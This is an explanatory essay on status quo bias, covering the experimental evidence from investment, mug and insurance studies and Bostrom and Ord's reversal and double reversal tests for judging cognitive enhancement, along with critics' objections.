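# Status quo bias and the reversal test in judging new technologies

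## What is status quo bias, and how is it shown?

Status quo bias is the tendency to favour the present state merely because it is the present state. Economists and psychologists began to measure it in the 1980s, in choices about investments, coffee mugs and insurance policies. Philosophers later became interested because it could also distort opinions on bigger questions, such as whether to alter human biology or how fast to develop a powerful technology.

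People who oppose increasing something often oppose decreasing it too. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) use human intelligence as an example. They suppose that most people who expect harm from a safe method of raising intelligence would also expect harm from a safe method of lowering it. Anyone who holds both views must think that the present level is about right. Sometimes there is good reason to think so. For example, a person who wants the living room neither warmer nor colder has probably already set the thermostat to a comfortable temperature. But nobody chose the average intelligence of the species, so the claim that its present level is about right needs an argument.

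The *status quo* is the state of affairs that exists now, or the one that will follow if nobody intervenes. These can differ, since a patient who refuses treatment for a worsening illness does not keep today's health. A *status quo preference* is any preference for keeping things as they are, whatever the reasons behind it. Bostrom and Ord define *status quo bias* more narrowly, as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". Preferring the present state is therefore not in itself an error. For example, a tenant who stays put because moving is expensive has a status quo preference but is not biased.

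Economists use the term more loosely. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), who named the effect in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, write that the cost of switching can itself introduce a status quo bias. Finding bias in their sense therefore does not by itself show that people made an error, so it matters which of their results could have a sensible explanation.

### Choices with and without a status quo

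In the economist's standard model of rational choice, only the features a person cares about should affect their choice, so a label such as "your current plan" should make no difference. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested this by giving a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree.

In the neutral version of one question, students imagined inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and chose among four investments. In four other versions, the great-uncle had left a portfolio, much of it already in one of the four investments, and students read that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. Each student saw only one version. If students had chosen on merit alone, each investment should have drawn about the same share of them in all five versions.

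| Investment | Neutral wording | As the status quo | As an alternative to the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 18% | 28% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 18% | 29% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 32% | 47% | 21% |

Each investment was most popular when it was the status quo. The groups were small, though, and the gap between the last two columns was too large to put down to chance only for municipal bonds. Bostrom and Ord retell this question with the moderate-risk company as the status quo and report that the designated option became "much more popular". For that company, the share rose from 32% to 39% (seven of eighteen students).

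Other questions gave stronger results. When students had to divide a road-safety budget between safer cars and safer highways, 18% chose a 70–30 split in favour of cars if no budget yet existed. When 70–30 was the existing budget, 52% chose it. Across the whole questionnaire, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared how often students chose an option when it was the status quo and when it was an alternative. Options were chosen significantly more often as the status quo in 31 of 54 comparisons. At the lenient 10% threshold they used, chance alone would produce only about five such results.

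They also fitted a rough line through all the data. Let *N* be the share of people who choose an option under neutral wording, *S* its share as the status quo, and *A* its share as an alternative:

*S* = 0.17 + 0.83*N*  and  *A* = 0.83*N*

Making an option the status quo raises the share of students who choose it from 50% to about 59%, or from 10% to about 25%. The increase is 0.17(1 − *N*), where *N* is the share who would choose the option on its merits, so less popular options gain more.

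One question was about a quantity instead of a list of options, which makes it more like disputes over whether to have more or less of something. Students played a water commissioner dividing water between a town and its farmers during a drought. The previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version, and the students gave it an average of 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. A higher inherited figure therefore led to a higher average allocation, but tripling the figure raised the average by less than a third.

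Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked for the bias outside the classroom, in the health plans of Harvard employees. Only 3 or 4% switched plans in a typical year. Among staff aged 21 to 31, 6.4% of new enrollees chose Blue Cross/Blue Shield, the plan that had dominated in 1980, while 27.4% of those who had enrolled before 1980 still held it. For staff aged 52 to 61, the figures were 24.7% and 50%. These were real choices with money at stake, but they are poor evidence of error, because leaving Blue Cross could mean leaving a trusted doctor. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan with the same free choice of doctor appeared, hundreds of members moved to it, as one would expect of people loyal to their doctors.

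### Mugs, chocolate and electricity

The best-known demonstration used real objects. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave 76 students a coffee mug each, which they kept while filling in a short questionnaire. He then offered to swap it for a large Swiss chocolate bar. Another 87 students got the chocolate first and could swap it for a mug. To trade, a student only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper, and an experimenter made the exchange on the spot. A further 55 students started with neither item and chose between the two.

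Of the students who simply chose, 56% took the mug and 44% the chocolate. Since the groups were comparable, about 44% of the mug owners and 56% of the chocolate owners should have wanted to trade. Only 11% of the mug owners and 10% of the chocolate owners did. People value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the *endowment effect*.

Bostrom and Ord point out that the result need not involve any mistake. The students may have grown fond of their mugs, and it is not irrational to keep something one is fond of. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment with pens that counts somewhat against this explanation. Students who owned a pen were much more likely to prefer a pen to chocolate than students who did not (56% against 24%), yet they did not rate pens as more attractive. Ownership seems to add the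 pain of giving the thing up. Wanting to avoid that pain is less than fondness, but it is not an error, because a person may reasonably want to avoid a pain, even a silly one.

Fondness is a less likely explanation when people prefer to keep an electricity service with frequent power cuts. In *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) surveyed household electricity customers in California, some with reliable service and others with frequent outages, and asked each to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the other group's less reliable service at a 30% discount. Of those with frequent outages, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service for 30% more.

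The two groups cannot both be right about the same trade-off unless they differ in some relevant way. Kahneman and colleagues report that differences in income and electricity use were minor, but they concede that people with frequent outages may have adapted to them. A household that already owns candles and a camping stove has less to gain from a steadier supply. Knetsch decided who got a mug in his experiment, whereas nobody assigned the power cuts at random.

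### Why people stay put

Economists first turn to *loss aversion* to explain status quo bias. People give losses more weight than gains of the same size, about twice as much for modest sums of money, and they measure both from their current position. Suppose that a change would make someone gain 10 units of one good and lose 8 units of another. With losses counted double, the change looks like 10 − 16 = −6, so the person refuses it. If the same person started in the other state, the reverse change would bring a gain of 8 and a loss of 10, which looks like 8 − 20 = −12, so the person would refuse that too. Loss aversion can thus make someone oppose a move in either direction, although one of the two states must be at least as good as the other.

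The endowment effect is plausibly loss aversion applied to possessions. Kahneman and colleagues report another mug experiment, in which owners wanted a median of $7.12 to give up a mug. Students without a mug chose between receiving one and receiving money, and they switched to the money at $3.12. Both groups faced the same decision, to go home with a mug or with cash.

But loss aversion probably does not explain all of status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias in questions whose wording mentioned no gains or losses. They attributed part of it to *regret avoidance*, because people blame themselves more for a bad result when they caused it by doing something new. A related bias, *omission bias*, is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. Changing things usually requires action and keeping them the same usually does not, so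 the two biases tend to produce the same behaviour. Bostrom and Ord note that some findings attributed to one may be due to the other.

People can have good reasons to stick with the status quo. Switching may be expensive or take effort. Working out which option is best takes time, so someone who has done it once may sensibly decline to do it again. People also know more about what they already have, and sometimes they love it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to make way for a strip mine. The government offered to rebuild it nearby, and its planners drew up scores of layouts. The townspeople chose one very like the old town, including its winding streets. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this choice to status quo bias, arguing that the old layout was probably inefficient. But the residents may have cared more about recognising their home than about efficient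 streets, and the anecdote doesn't show which explanation is right.

The experiments deal with some of these explanations better than others. The portfolio question explicitly excludes switching costs, and Knetsch's coloured paper nearly eliminated them. The budget question is weaker because, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser admit, a student who knew little about road safety could keep the existing split on the reasonable guess that somebody had chosen it for a good reason.

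### How well the effect holds up

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four questions from the 1988 experiment with American adults from an online work platform, 311 in one round and 316 in another a year later. They registered their plans in advance, which keeps researchers from searching the data for a result. They had reason to check the original findings because, by their calculation, the 1988 experiment had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

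The effect appeared again in three of the four scenarios. It was most robust for the road-safety budget, where the odds of choosing an option were generally at least two and a half times as high when it was the status quo as when it was an alternative. It also appeared for the choice among college jobs and, more weakly, for the great-uncle's portfolio, where the results for the moderate-risk and high-risk companies were again not statistically significant.

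The scenario that failed to replicate was about the colour of a car. The buyer has ordered a wagon, and the dealer rings to say that one is available in, for example, red. The buyer may take it or ask for another colour. In the 1988 study, people chose each of the four colours more often when it was the status quo. In the replication, no colour gained significantly in both rounds. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the colour only requires telling the dealer and carries no risk, most people know which colours they like, and the status quo was two days old and someone else had chosen it. They could not test which of these reasons mattered.

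The effect was strongest for the budget, where deferring to the existing choice makes some sense, and it faded for the car, where there is hardly any sensible reason to do so. This casts doubt on reading the original results as pure irrationality. But four scenarios are too few to establish a pattern, and the portfolio scenario still showed a modest effect even though it stated that switching was nearly free. Xiao and colleagues accept that the bias exists but advise caution about calling it pervasive.

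The effect also appears outside samples of students and online workers. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, included Knetsch's exchange experiment in a representative survey of German households. Interviewers gave people either a towel or a notebook at random, each worth about five euros, and offered a swap at the end. Across about 2,800 decisions, 32% of people traded, compared with the half expected if ownership made no difference. The effect is clear but much weaker than in Knetsch's classroom, where one student in ten traded, although the comparison is loose because the goods were different. People who traded were also more likely to move house within the next year, which suggests that the task measures something relevant beyond small exchanges. How much people traded was unrelated to their loss aversion in gambles, another sign that loss aversion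 may not fully explain the effect.

Practice and prompting seem to weaken the effect. In *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?*, a 2013 health insurance experiment, the starting policy swayed people's first choice, but the differences between the groups were no longer significant in later rounds. *Breaking the Status-Quo*, a 2026 experiment, reports that a short exercise in reflecting on their own thinking made entrepreneurs rely less on the status quo. The order in which people consider their options also matters, at least for framing effects, the broader group of cases in which wording sways a choice. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) puts the average effect at 0.92 standard deviations, and at 0.39 when experimenters changed the order in which people considered the options.

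These experiments show bias in a group, but not which of its members were biased. Knetsch could show that ownership had swayed his students as a group because he had handed out the gifts and had other students to compare them with. But more than half of the 89% who kept their mugs would presumably have picked the mug anyway, and we can't tell from his figures which students those were. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the results to their own subjects, most readily accepted that the group had shown the bias but were a little sceptical that they would fall for it themselves, and some of them must have been right.

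Status quo bias is harder to show in opinions about a new technology, because no experimenter can raise half the population in a different world and compare the answers. The laboratory evidence is a reason to suspect the bias when people defend the present amount of something. But it cannot show that a given person's opinion comes from the bias, since that person may have reasons the experiments didn't cover. Bostrom and Ord devised their reversal test for this situation. It involves asking the person about a change in the opposite direction, and then why the present amount should be best.

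## How does the reversal test work?

Bostrom and Ord begin by imagining a medically safe, affordable form of genetic engineering that raises human intelligence. They ask whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Nobody can work this out rigorously, because it would mean predicting how society, culture and politics would change, and then judging whether the result was better than what we have now. People therefore rely on intuition, as they do when deciding whether to marry or support a major social reform, and intuitions can be biased.

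Many critics expected enhancing human intelligence to have bad consequences. Smarter people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent deadlier weapons, and if only some people got the treatment, they might oppress the rest. Others doubted that enhancement would bring any benefit. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, argued that an improvement no longer raises anyone's social status once most people share it, and asked what the status of Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there.

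Supporters of enhancement may suspect that these critics just dislike new things, and the critics can reply that the supporters just like them. Hofmann (2020) calls the supporters' tendency progress bias in *Progress bias versus status quo bias*. Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to decide between the two intuitions.

### The test and its rationale

The reversal test applies to a *parameter*, a quantity that could be higher or lower, such as average intelligence or lifespan. It has four steps:

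1. Find someone who thinks that changing the parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also have bad consequences overall.
3. If they say yes, ask why no change to the parameter could improve things.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence seems to believe that the present average is a *local optimum*, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.

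It is odd to believe without a reason that a parameter's current value is a local optimum. On a graph of how good the consequences are at each value of the parameter, the local optima are the peaks, and there are usually few of them. Almost everywhere else the curve slopes, so a small change in one direction would improve the consequences. Unless something has pushed the parameter towards a peak, it would be a coincidence to find it there.

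Kahane and Savulescu (2015) argue in *Normal Human Variation* that evolution, upbringing and social pressure largely determine the natural level of a human trait, and that none of these is directed at what we value. The natural level is therefore unlikely to be the best one, though they don't claim it is random or useless. They conclude that there is some reason "to either raise or lower" it.

The reversal test can show that two opinions fit together badly, but not which one to drop. A critic of enhancement could become consistent by favouring lower intelligence. Few would, but people do sometimes want less of other parameters. The test also detects only bias towards the status quo, not bias towards change. An enthusiast who wants more intelligence and opposes having less of it passes automatically, however little thought they have given the matter.

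Failing the test shifts the burden of proof but does not prove bias, because someone who can't meet that burden may be bad at explaining a sound view. In the formal statement of the test, a person who has no explanation gives us only "reason to suspect" status quo bias.

Elsewhere, Bostrom and Ord go further and say the test is meant to remove status quo bias as well as detect it. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* likewise presents it as a tool for overcoming the bias. Bostrom and Ord infer that if someone's considered judgement changes after the test, the earlier judgement must have been biased. But people also change their minds because a question brings up something they had overlooked. Someone asked to consider lower intelligence may realise that it would slow the search for cures, and then that higher intelligence would speed it up. That person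 had missed a consideration, which can happen without bias.

### Small steps and large jumps

A person can oppose a change in both directions without believing that the present value is a local optimum. It depends on how large the changes are. Suppose, to invent an example, that having an amount *x* of something is worth

*V*(*x*) = −(*x* − 6)²

and that the present amount is 5. The best amount is 6.

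| Change | New amount | Value | Compared with now (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 1 | 6 | 0 | Better |
| Down by 1 | 4 | −4 | Worse |
| Up by 3 | 8 | −4 | Worse |
| Down by 3 | 2 | −16 | Worse |

Suppose the present amount is 5 and value peaks at 6. Moving to 8 would overshoot the peak and give a lower value than staying at 5. Someone who opposes moving to 8 and also opposes moving to 2 is right both times, although 5 is not the best amount. If value changes without sudden breaks, these two opinions imply only that there is a peak somewhere between 2 and 8.

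The example also suggests that opposing small changes in both directions deserves more suspicion than opposing large ones, because it is right only if the present amount happens to be very close to the peak. On a symmetrical hill of this shape, jumps of size *d* up and down both make things worse exactly when the peak is within *d*/2 of the present amount. If all we know is that the peak is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the chance that both jumps are harmful is *d*/10. That is 2% for jumps of 0.2 and 30% for jumps of 3.

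Bostrom and Ord write in a footnote that for very large changes the test tends to give "a less definite verdict", because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. This deserves more than a footnote, since many of the proposals people argue about are large. Someone who objects both to turning everyone into a genius and to giving everyone brain damage has not said whether people should be made slightly smarter, so a fair use of the test has to include small changes.

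The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, came close to applying a reversal test to lifespan. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the Council worried that a life might be worth less if it were too long. It then asked whether people already lived too long, and whether we should undo some of the past century's gains if we could. It said that it would not favour this, but that it did not consider the present average ideal either. It dropped the subject after noting that average life expectancy in the United States had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum lifespan had hardly changed.

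Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse, it owes us an argument. That is fair, but the council's stated worry was about "substantially longer lifespans". It could consistently oppose doubling the human lifespan, oppose shortening it, and welcome another five years. The council never said whether it would welcome those five years, and it has to argue that the present lifespan is best only if it would not.

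### Adaptation, transition costs and whose benefit counts

Some defenders of the present value can meet the challenge. Bostrom and Ord give the best answers they can for opponents of raising intelligence, and argue that none of them works for intelligence, though they may work in other cases.

One answer is that evolution has found the best value. This is plausible for the size of the human heart relative to the body. Natural selection would have weeded out people whose hearts were much too big or too small, so it would be no coincidence if the average size were close to the best one. Anyone who says that the average heart is the wrong size should have to explain why.

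They find four weaknesses in this answer when it is applied to intelligence. The first is that our surroundings have changed. A taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce, but now it contributes to obesity and diabetes. Reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material matter far more today than they did on the savanna.

The drawbacks of greater intelligence have also shrunk. A larger brain uses more energy, which was a serious problem when food was short, and a larger head made birth more dangerous before caesarean sections. Evolution may have settled on a compromise between intelligence and these drawbacks, but the best compromise would be different now.

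Some improvements may also never have evolved. If a trait helps only when fully developed and does harm at the intermediate stages, it might require several mutations at once, which may never have happened. Finally, natural selection favours traits that spread genes, even if they are bad for people. For example, a capacity for cruelty could have helped our ancestors reproduce.

This is a convincing case against assuming that intelligence is at its best level, but it assumes that the technology is medically safe. That assumption excludes the version of the adaptation answer that is most worrying in practice, which is that the body may depend on the present level of intelligence in ways nobody has noticed. A doctor offering a real treatment would need evidence to rule this out.

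Another answer accepts that a different value would be better but objects to the *transition costs*, the one-off costs of moving from one state to another. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States switching to the metric system. Few people doubt that metric units are superior, but an American could still oppose the switch because replacing the old units might cost more than it was worth.

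Higher intelligence would also cause some disruption. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, game designers might have to make their games harder, and some parents would raise children much cleverer than they are. Bostrom and Ord think it is easy to exaggerate such problems. Schools already rewrite curricula for trivial reasons, and plenty of bright children have less bright parents, yet nobody wishes those children were less bright. Above all, people would go through the disruption only once and would keep the benefits permanently.

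In the numerical example, suppose that *V* measures value per year and that any change loses 2 units once. Moving from 5 to 6 gains 1 unit a year, which makes up for the loss after two years. If the loss were 200 units, it would take two centuries. Switching to the metric system would also bring a one-time loss and a permanent benefit, and Bostrom and Ord still call it unclear whether the United States should switch. A permanent benefit therefore isn't enough to justify a change, and someone has to estimate how large the loss and the benefit are. Bostrom and Ord concede that nobody could weigh every loss from a transition exactly, and that the intuitions people would use instead are again open to status quo bias.

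A less familiar answer relies on a *person-affecting view*, which holds that what matters morally is benefit and harm to people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. On this view, there is no general reason to bring especially fortunate people into existence. Suppose parents choose an embryo because it is likely to be more intelligent than the others. They have had one child instead of another without making anyone smarter, and the intelligent child's good life gives them no reason to make that choice.

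Bostrom and Ord respond by reversing the choice. Almost everyone thinks it would be bad to select embryos for a disorder that causes severe intellectual disability. Someone who holds a person-affecting view has to explain why, perhaps by pointing to the effects on people already alive. But a more capable younger generation could also benefit those people, by inventing more cures and taking better care of the old. The person then needs to say why such effects count against selecting for lower intelligence but not in favour of selecting for higher intelligence.

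The person-affecting answer is weaker still when the treatment is for people who already exist. Nobody would eat lead paint to become a little less intelligent. If becoming less intelligent would be bad for us, then either becoming a little more intelligent would be good for us or we already happen to have the ideal amount of intelligence.

Very large enhancements are harder to judge because they might change someone so much that the original person no longer exists. Bostrom and Ord compare this to growing up, which transforms a child's mind without being bad for the child. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a small child has few commitments to lose, while an adult may have a marriage, a vocation and a faith that would not survive the change.

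They also consider the answer that it may be prudent to keep the status quo when the possible losses are much greater than the possible gains. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that they failed to recognise another way to meet the burden of proof.

### The poisoned water supply

Because transition costs are hard to weigh, Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the *double reversal test*. They imagine that a chemical has entered the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Nobody can remove it or find other water, but scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel out the damage. It seems obvious that people should take the therapy.

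Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. The brain damage will gradually heal, but the effect of the therapy will remain, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. They could prevent this by pouring fresh poison into the water, or by having brain surgery to keep their intelligence where it is. Bostrom and Ord think that preventing the increase would be absurd, and most readers will agree.

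Suppose average intelligence is 100 today, the poison lowers it by 10 points and the therapy raises it by 10.

| Situation | If people do nothing | If people intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water, as today | 100 | 110, by taking the therapy |
| Poison enters the water | 90 | 100, by taking the therapy |
| Poison disappears, after everyone has had the therapy | 110 | 100, by adding poison or having surgery |

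The choice is between 100 and 110 both today and when the poison disappears. Somebody who prefers 100 today but 110 after the poison has gone has changed their preference between the same two levels. The main difference is which level comes about if people do nothing.

Today the status quo of 100 is both the current level and the level that will continue if nobody acts. A person who wants to keep it at 100 might therefore be attached to that level or might just prefer not to interfere. After the disaster, these motives lead to different choices. When the poison is about to disappear, keeping the level at 100 requires action, and doing nothing lets it rise to 110. People who really believed that 100 was the best level would have a reason to act. If they are happy to let it rise, it is hard to see how they can still object to 110 because of its consequences.

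The double reversal test therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the simple one. Someone who fails the simple test has two opinions to explain, but someone who would take the therapy and not undo it has accepted that 110 is better than 100, and so has a reason to want the therapy even if there had never been any poison. Bostrom and Ord add that this judgement already accounts for the other answers. If smarter children need new curricula, they will also need them when the poison disappears, so anyone content to let intelligence rise must think the benefits are worth that trouble.

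Bostrom and Ord look for differences between the two situations that could justify different verdicts. One is that people would be used to the idea of the therapy by the time the poison disappeared, so they might find the rise in intelligence less unsettling, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that this could matter enough to decide the question. Another possible difference is that enhancing healthy people sets a precedent for further enhancement, whereas repairing damage does not. In response, Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings, each of which people offset with therapy before it eventually wears off. Intelligence ends up far above today's level, and they ask at which point people should have refused the therapy or preserved the damage.

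The story is not entirely neutral, though. Undoing the therapy would mean poisoning the water or operating on healthy brains, and most people find both revolting. Some of that revulsion is at the act itself, which Bostrom and Ord mean to leave out because they are asking only about consequences. Suppose instead that the therapy were a daily pill. When the poison disappeared, people could return to 100 by no longer taking it. Most would probably keep taking it, but stopping would not be absurd. The pill version better tests what people think about the consequences, and it makes Bostrom and Ord's conclusion a little less obvious.

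Experience with the therapy may also matter. By the end of the story, people have lived with it for years and know that it has done them no harm. Someone offered it today would know this only because the thought experiment guarantees it. But nobody in the story has lived in a society whose average is 110, so worries about boredom, competition and weapons would be just as unresolved when the poison disappeared as they are now. Anyone who opposes enhancement on those grounds ought to be worried then too.

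### Who should have to give reasons?

The burden of proof has attracted the sharpest criticism. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects that writers throughout the ethics of new technology start with "if this ever became possible" and a few lines later treat the technology as something society must deal with now. He thinks ethical attention is scarce and should go to technologies that exist or are on the way.

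He has two main complaints about the reversal test. The first is that it presents a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing cognitive enhancement. The second is that it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. People who wanted action on global warming had to produce evidence that the threat was real. In his view, Bostrom and Ord excuse the promoters of an unknown future from this duty and demand a justification from anyone who refuses to prepare for it. He compares this to the creationist tactic of treating evolution as just another unproven theory because biologists can't prove it absolutely.

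The criticism that the reversal test poses a false choice is mostly unfair. Someone can oppose a change because of its transition costs without believing that the present is best, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. A person can also decline to predict the consequences. The test applies only to people who have judged that a change would be bad overall, so it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the technology is too remote to be worth discussing.

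The comparison with creationism fails for a related reason. Creationists give no reason to expect evolution to be false, but Bostrom and Ord give a reason to doubt that the present value is the best one, because few possible values are. The critics who expect enhancement to bring boredom and oppression are also making claims about an unknown future, so by Nordmann's own standard they should have evidence too.

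But he has a point that failing to meet a burden of proof doesn't settle which policy to adopt. *Burden of proof in bioethics* criticises a common strategy, used in debates about organ sales and human enhancement, among others, in which someone makes an initial case for a policy and then says that everyone must accept it unless opponents can refute it. If a critic can't explain why intelligence should stay as it is, we may doubt the critic's prediction, but it doesn't follow that a government should pay for enhancement research. That money could do other things, so people who want it spent on this research still have to make their case.

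Birch (2008), whom Bostrom and Ord had quoted as one of the opponents, replied in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* that the test treats human traits as points on a single continuous scale, with the good at one end. He argued that this makes sense only if we have assumed from the start what is good. Bostrom and Ord had partly anticipated this objection. They do not assume that intelligence is a single trait, and they say that the same argument could apply separately to memory, verbal fluency or musical talent. The test also does not require more of a trait to be better, since people can pass it by preferring less.

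Birch's more interesting objection is that two opposite changes can be bad for unrelated reasons. He suggests that raising intelligence might threaten equality, while lowering it might threaten justice. This is true, but it does not defeat the test, because the test depends on the overall balance of good and bad, which can peak at some level whatever the reasons on each side. Someone who gives Birch's reasons still has to explain why they happen to balance at the present level.

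Sometimes it is easy to explain why a change in either direction would be worse. Bostrom and Ord admit that if a person's welfare is exactly average, raising or lowering it makes society less equal. That person's current welfare is therefore a local optimum as far as equality goes, and this is not a coincidence.

Suppose that only the rich could afford to become more intelligent, and that someone opposes this because it would increase inequality. Giving the rich slight brain damage would reduce inequality, but hardly anyone would favour it. Even people who care about equality therefore seem to think that other benefits of intelligence can outweigh equality. Opponents then need to explain why those benefits justify the intelligence that rich people have now but no more. They may well have an answer, for example that a gap becomes dangerous beyond a certain size.

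### Preferences that pass

The tests do not favour every kind of enhancement. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller. Doors, cars, beds and clothes fit people's current heights, so the change would be expensive, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain. A person can reasonably oppose making everyone either taller or shorter.

This preference also survives the double reversal test. If something threatened to make people shorter, it might be sensible to give them growth hormone. If the threat then passed, it might be sensible to stop the hormone so that people did not become too tall for their doorways. People would then be undoing the intervention, which they refused to do in the case of intelligence. The example is deliberately unrealistic. People have in fact grown taller because they eat better, and Bostrom and Ord do not suggest that anyone should try to prevent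 this.

Height also shows how a value can become the best one because people adapt to it. Nobody chose the average height, but people built a world around it. The same may be true of other parameters that society has had a long time to adjust to. The argument from coincidence is much weaker for these parameters because society has adapted to the current value, even if the value itself never moved closer to an optimum.

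People can also pass the test by favoring a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden", which roughly means accepting the children they get. The parameter is how much control parents have over their children's traits. They already have a good deal of control through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, embryo screening and upbringing. Someone who opposes giving them more should say whether they ought to have less. Bostrom and Ord read Sandel as saying that they should. On that reading, he is not defending the present amount and may pass the test, though he could still be wrong for reasons other than status quo bias.

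Bostrom and Ord notice that their tests seem to change fewer minds about economic policy than about altering human beings. They suggest that people may be less biased about economic policy because they have more experience thinking about it. Another possibility is that current economic policies are closer to the best ones than current human traits are. Governments set tax rates on purpose and revise them when they work badly, while average human intelligence was not set this way.

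### Objections that do not depend on consequences

The reversal tests apply only to claims about consequences. Someone who thinks that altering human genes is wrong in itself can consistently oppose using genetic engineering either to raise or to lower intelligence, without believing that the present level is best. The double reversal test doesn't challenge this position either, because such a person may see a moral difference between raising intelligence on purpose and allowing it to rise when a poison wears off. Bostrom and Ord accept that there may be such a difference.

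Nordmann objects on more general grounds. He concedes in a note that his complaint about a false choice does not straightforwardly apply to the poisoned water supply. But he thinks the example shows even more clearly what is wrong with the approach, because it treats a human being as a collection of separate quantities that engineers could adjust independently. He argues that people live at a particular point in history and have to judge from there. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to reject the question and will not feel much pressure from either test. But the argument does not help a critic who has already predicted that enhancement will make life worse.

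The two kinds of objection are often mixed together. Someone who calls enhancement hubris may mean that remaking human beings is arrogant even if all goes well. They may also mean that arrogant people make terrible mistakes, which is a prediction about consequences that the reversal test can address. Bostrom and Ord remark that with some critics, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass, it is sometimes hard to tell whether they object to the effects of an intervention or to intervening at all. One way to find out is to ask whether the critic would still object if everything turned out well. If so, the test does not apply to that objection.

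## Can a preference for the status quo be reasonable?

People who oppose changing a parameter in either direction can best defend their view by appealing to risk or to the worth of what already exists. Someone can agree that higher intelligence would be better for the species and still oppose any attempt to reach it, because the attempt might go terribly wrong. Others would object even to an attempt that was sure to succeed, because it would replace something they think is worth keeping. Parents, for example, aren't considered biased for not wanting to swap their child for a more talented one.

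### The argument from risk

Bostrom and Ord imagine a society that is probably not at a local optimum but does not know what a small change would do. If the change might improve things a little or make them much worse, keeping the status quo may be prudent. But they deny that uncertainty by itself is a reason to keep it, since uncertain consequences can turn out better than expected as well as worse. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, where an expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6 has an expected result of −2, while an even chance of gaining 6 or losing 2 is just as uncertain but has an expected result of +2.

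Bostrom and Ord count uncertainty about the results of enhancing intelligence as a strong reason in favour of it, because people today may be unable to foresee the benefits. They illustrate this with a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. They doubt that the tribe could have foreseen the technology that followed. It would have been even less able to foresee literature, music or humour, which it did not have the minds to enjoy. Bostrom and Ord add that harms may be easier to picture than benefits, which together with loss aversion would make people too cautious.

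But the tribe would also have failed to foresee the new diseases and burdens that came with human life. Measles, for example, needs a large population to keep circulating, and *Australopithecus* faced no risk of nuclear war. The story shows that the tribe would have predicted badly, but not that it would have been too pessimistic. Its tellers and audience also benefit from a change that has gone fairly well so far. If the tribe had made itself cleverer and then wiped itself out, nobody would be left to describe how the change went wrong.

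Some people think that decisions about a whole society should give extra weight to bad outcomes. Bostrom and Ord answer that this would still not make a good case against enhancement, because greater intelligence would reduce some threats while creating others. Cleverer people might protect themselves better against natural pandemics and notice dangers that nobody has yet understood. A cautious person therefore has to compare the risks with and without enhancement. That is correct, but Bostrom and Ord do not estimate either total, and the same cleverness could produce deadlier weapons. They show only that caution does not automatically favour the status quo.

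### Attempts that backfire

Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good for a parameter to be higher or lower, as if trying to raise it were the same as raising it. But people decide whether to make the attempt, and an attempt can *backfire*, failing in a way that leaves things worse than before. A fairer version of the test would compare an attempt to raise the parameter with an attempt to lower it.

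Someone who opposes attempts both to raise and to lower a value must still explain why, but they don't have to argue that the present value is a local optimum. They only need to show that trying to change it would, on average, do more harm than good.

An example shows why this matters. Take again the invented hill-shaped curve, with a present amount of 5 and a best amount of 6. A successful attempt to raise it by 1 would gain 1 unit of value. Suppose that an attempt that backfires lowers the amount to 4 instead, which loses 3 units. If *p* is the probability of success, the expected result is

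*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. With a 70% chance of success, the expected result is −0.2. A person who knows all this will refuse to try to raise the amount and will obviously refuse to try to lower it. They will fail the simple reversal test, unless they explain themselves, while knowing perfectly well that 6 is better than 5.

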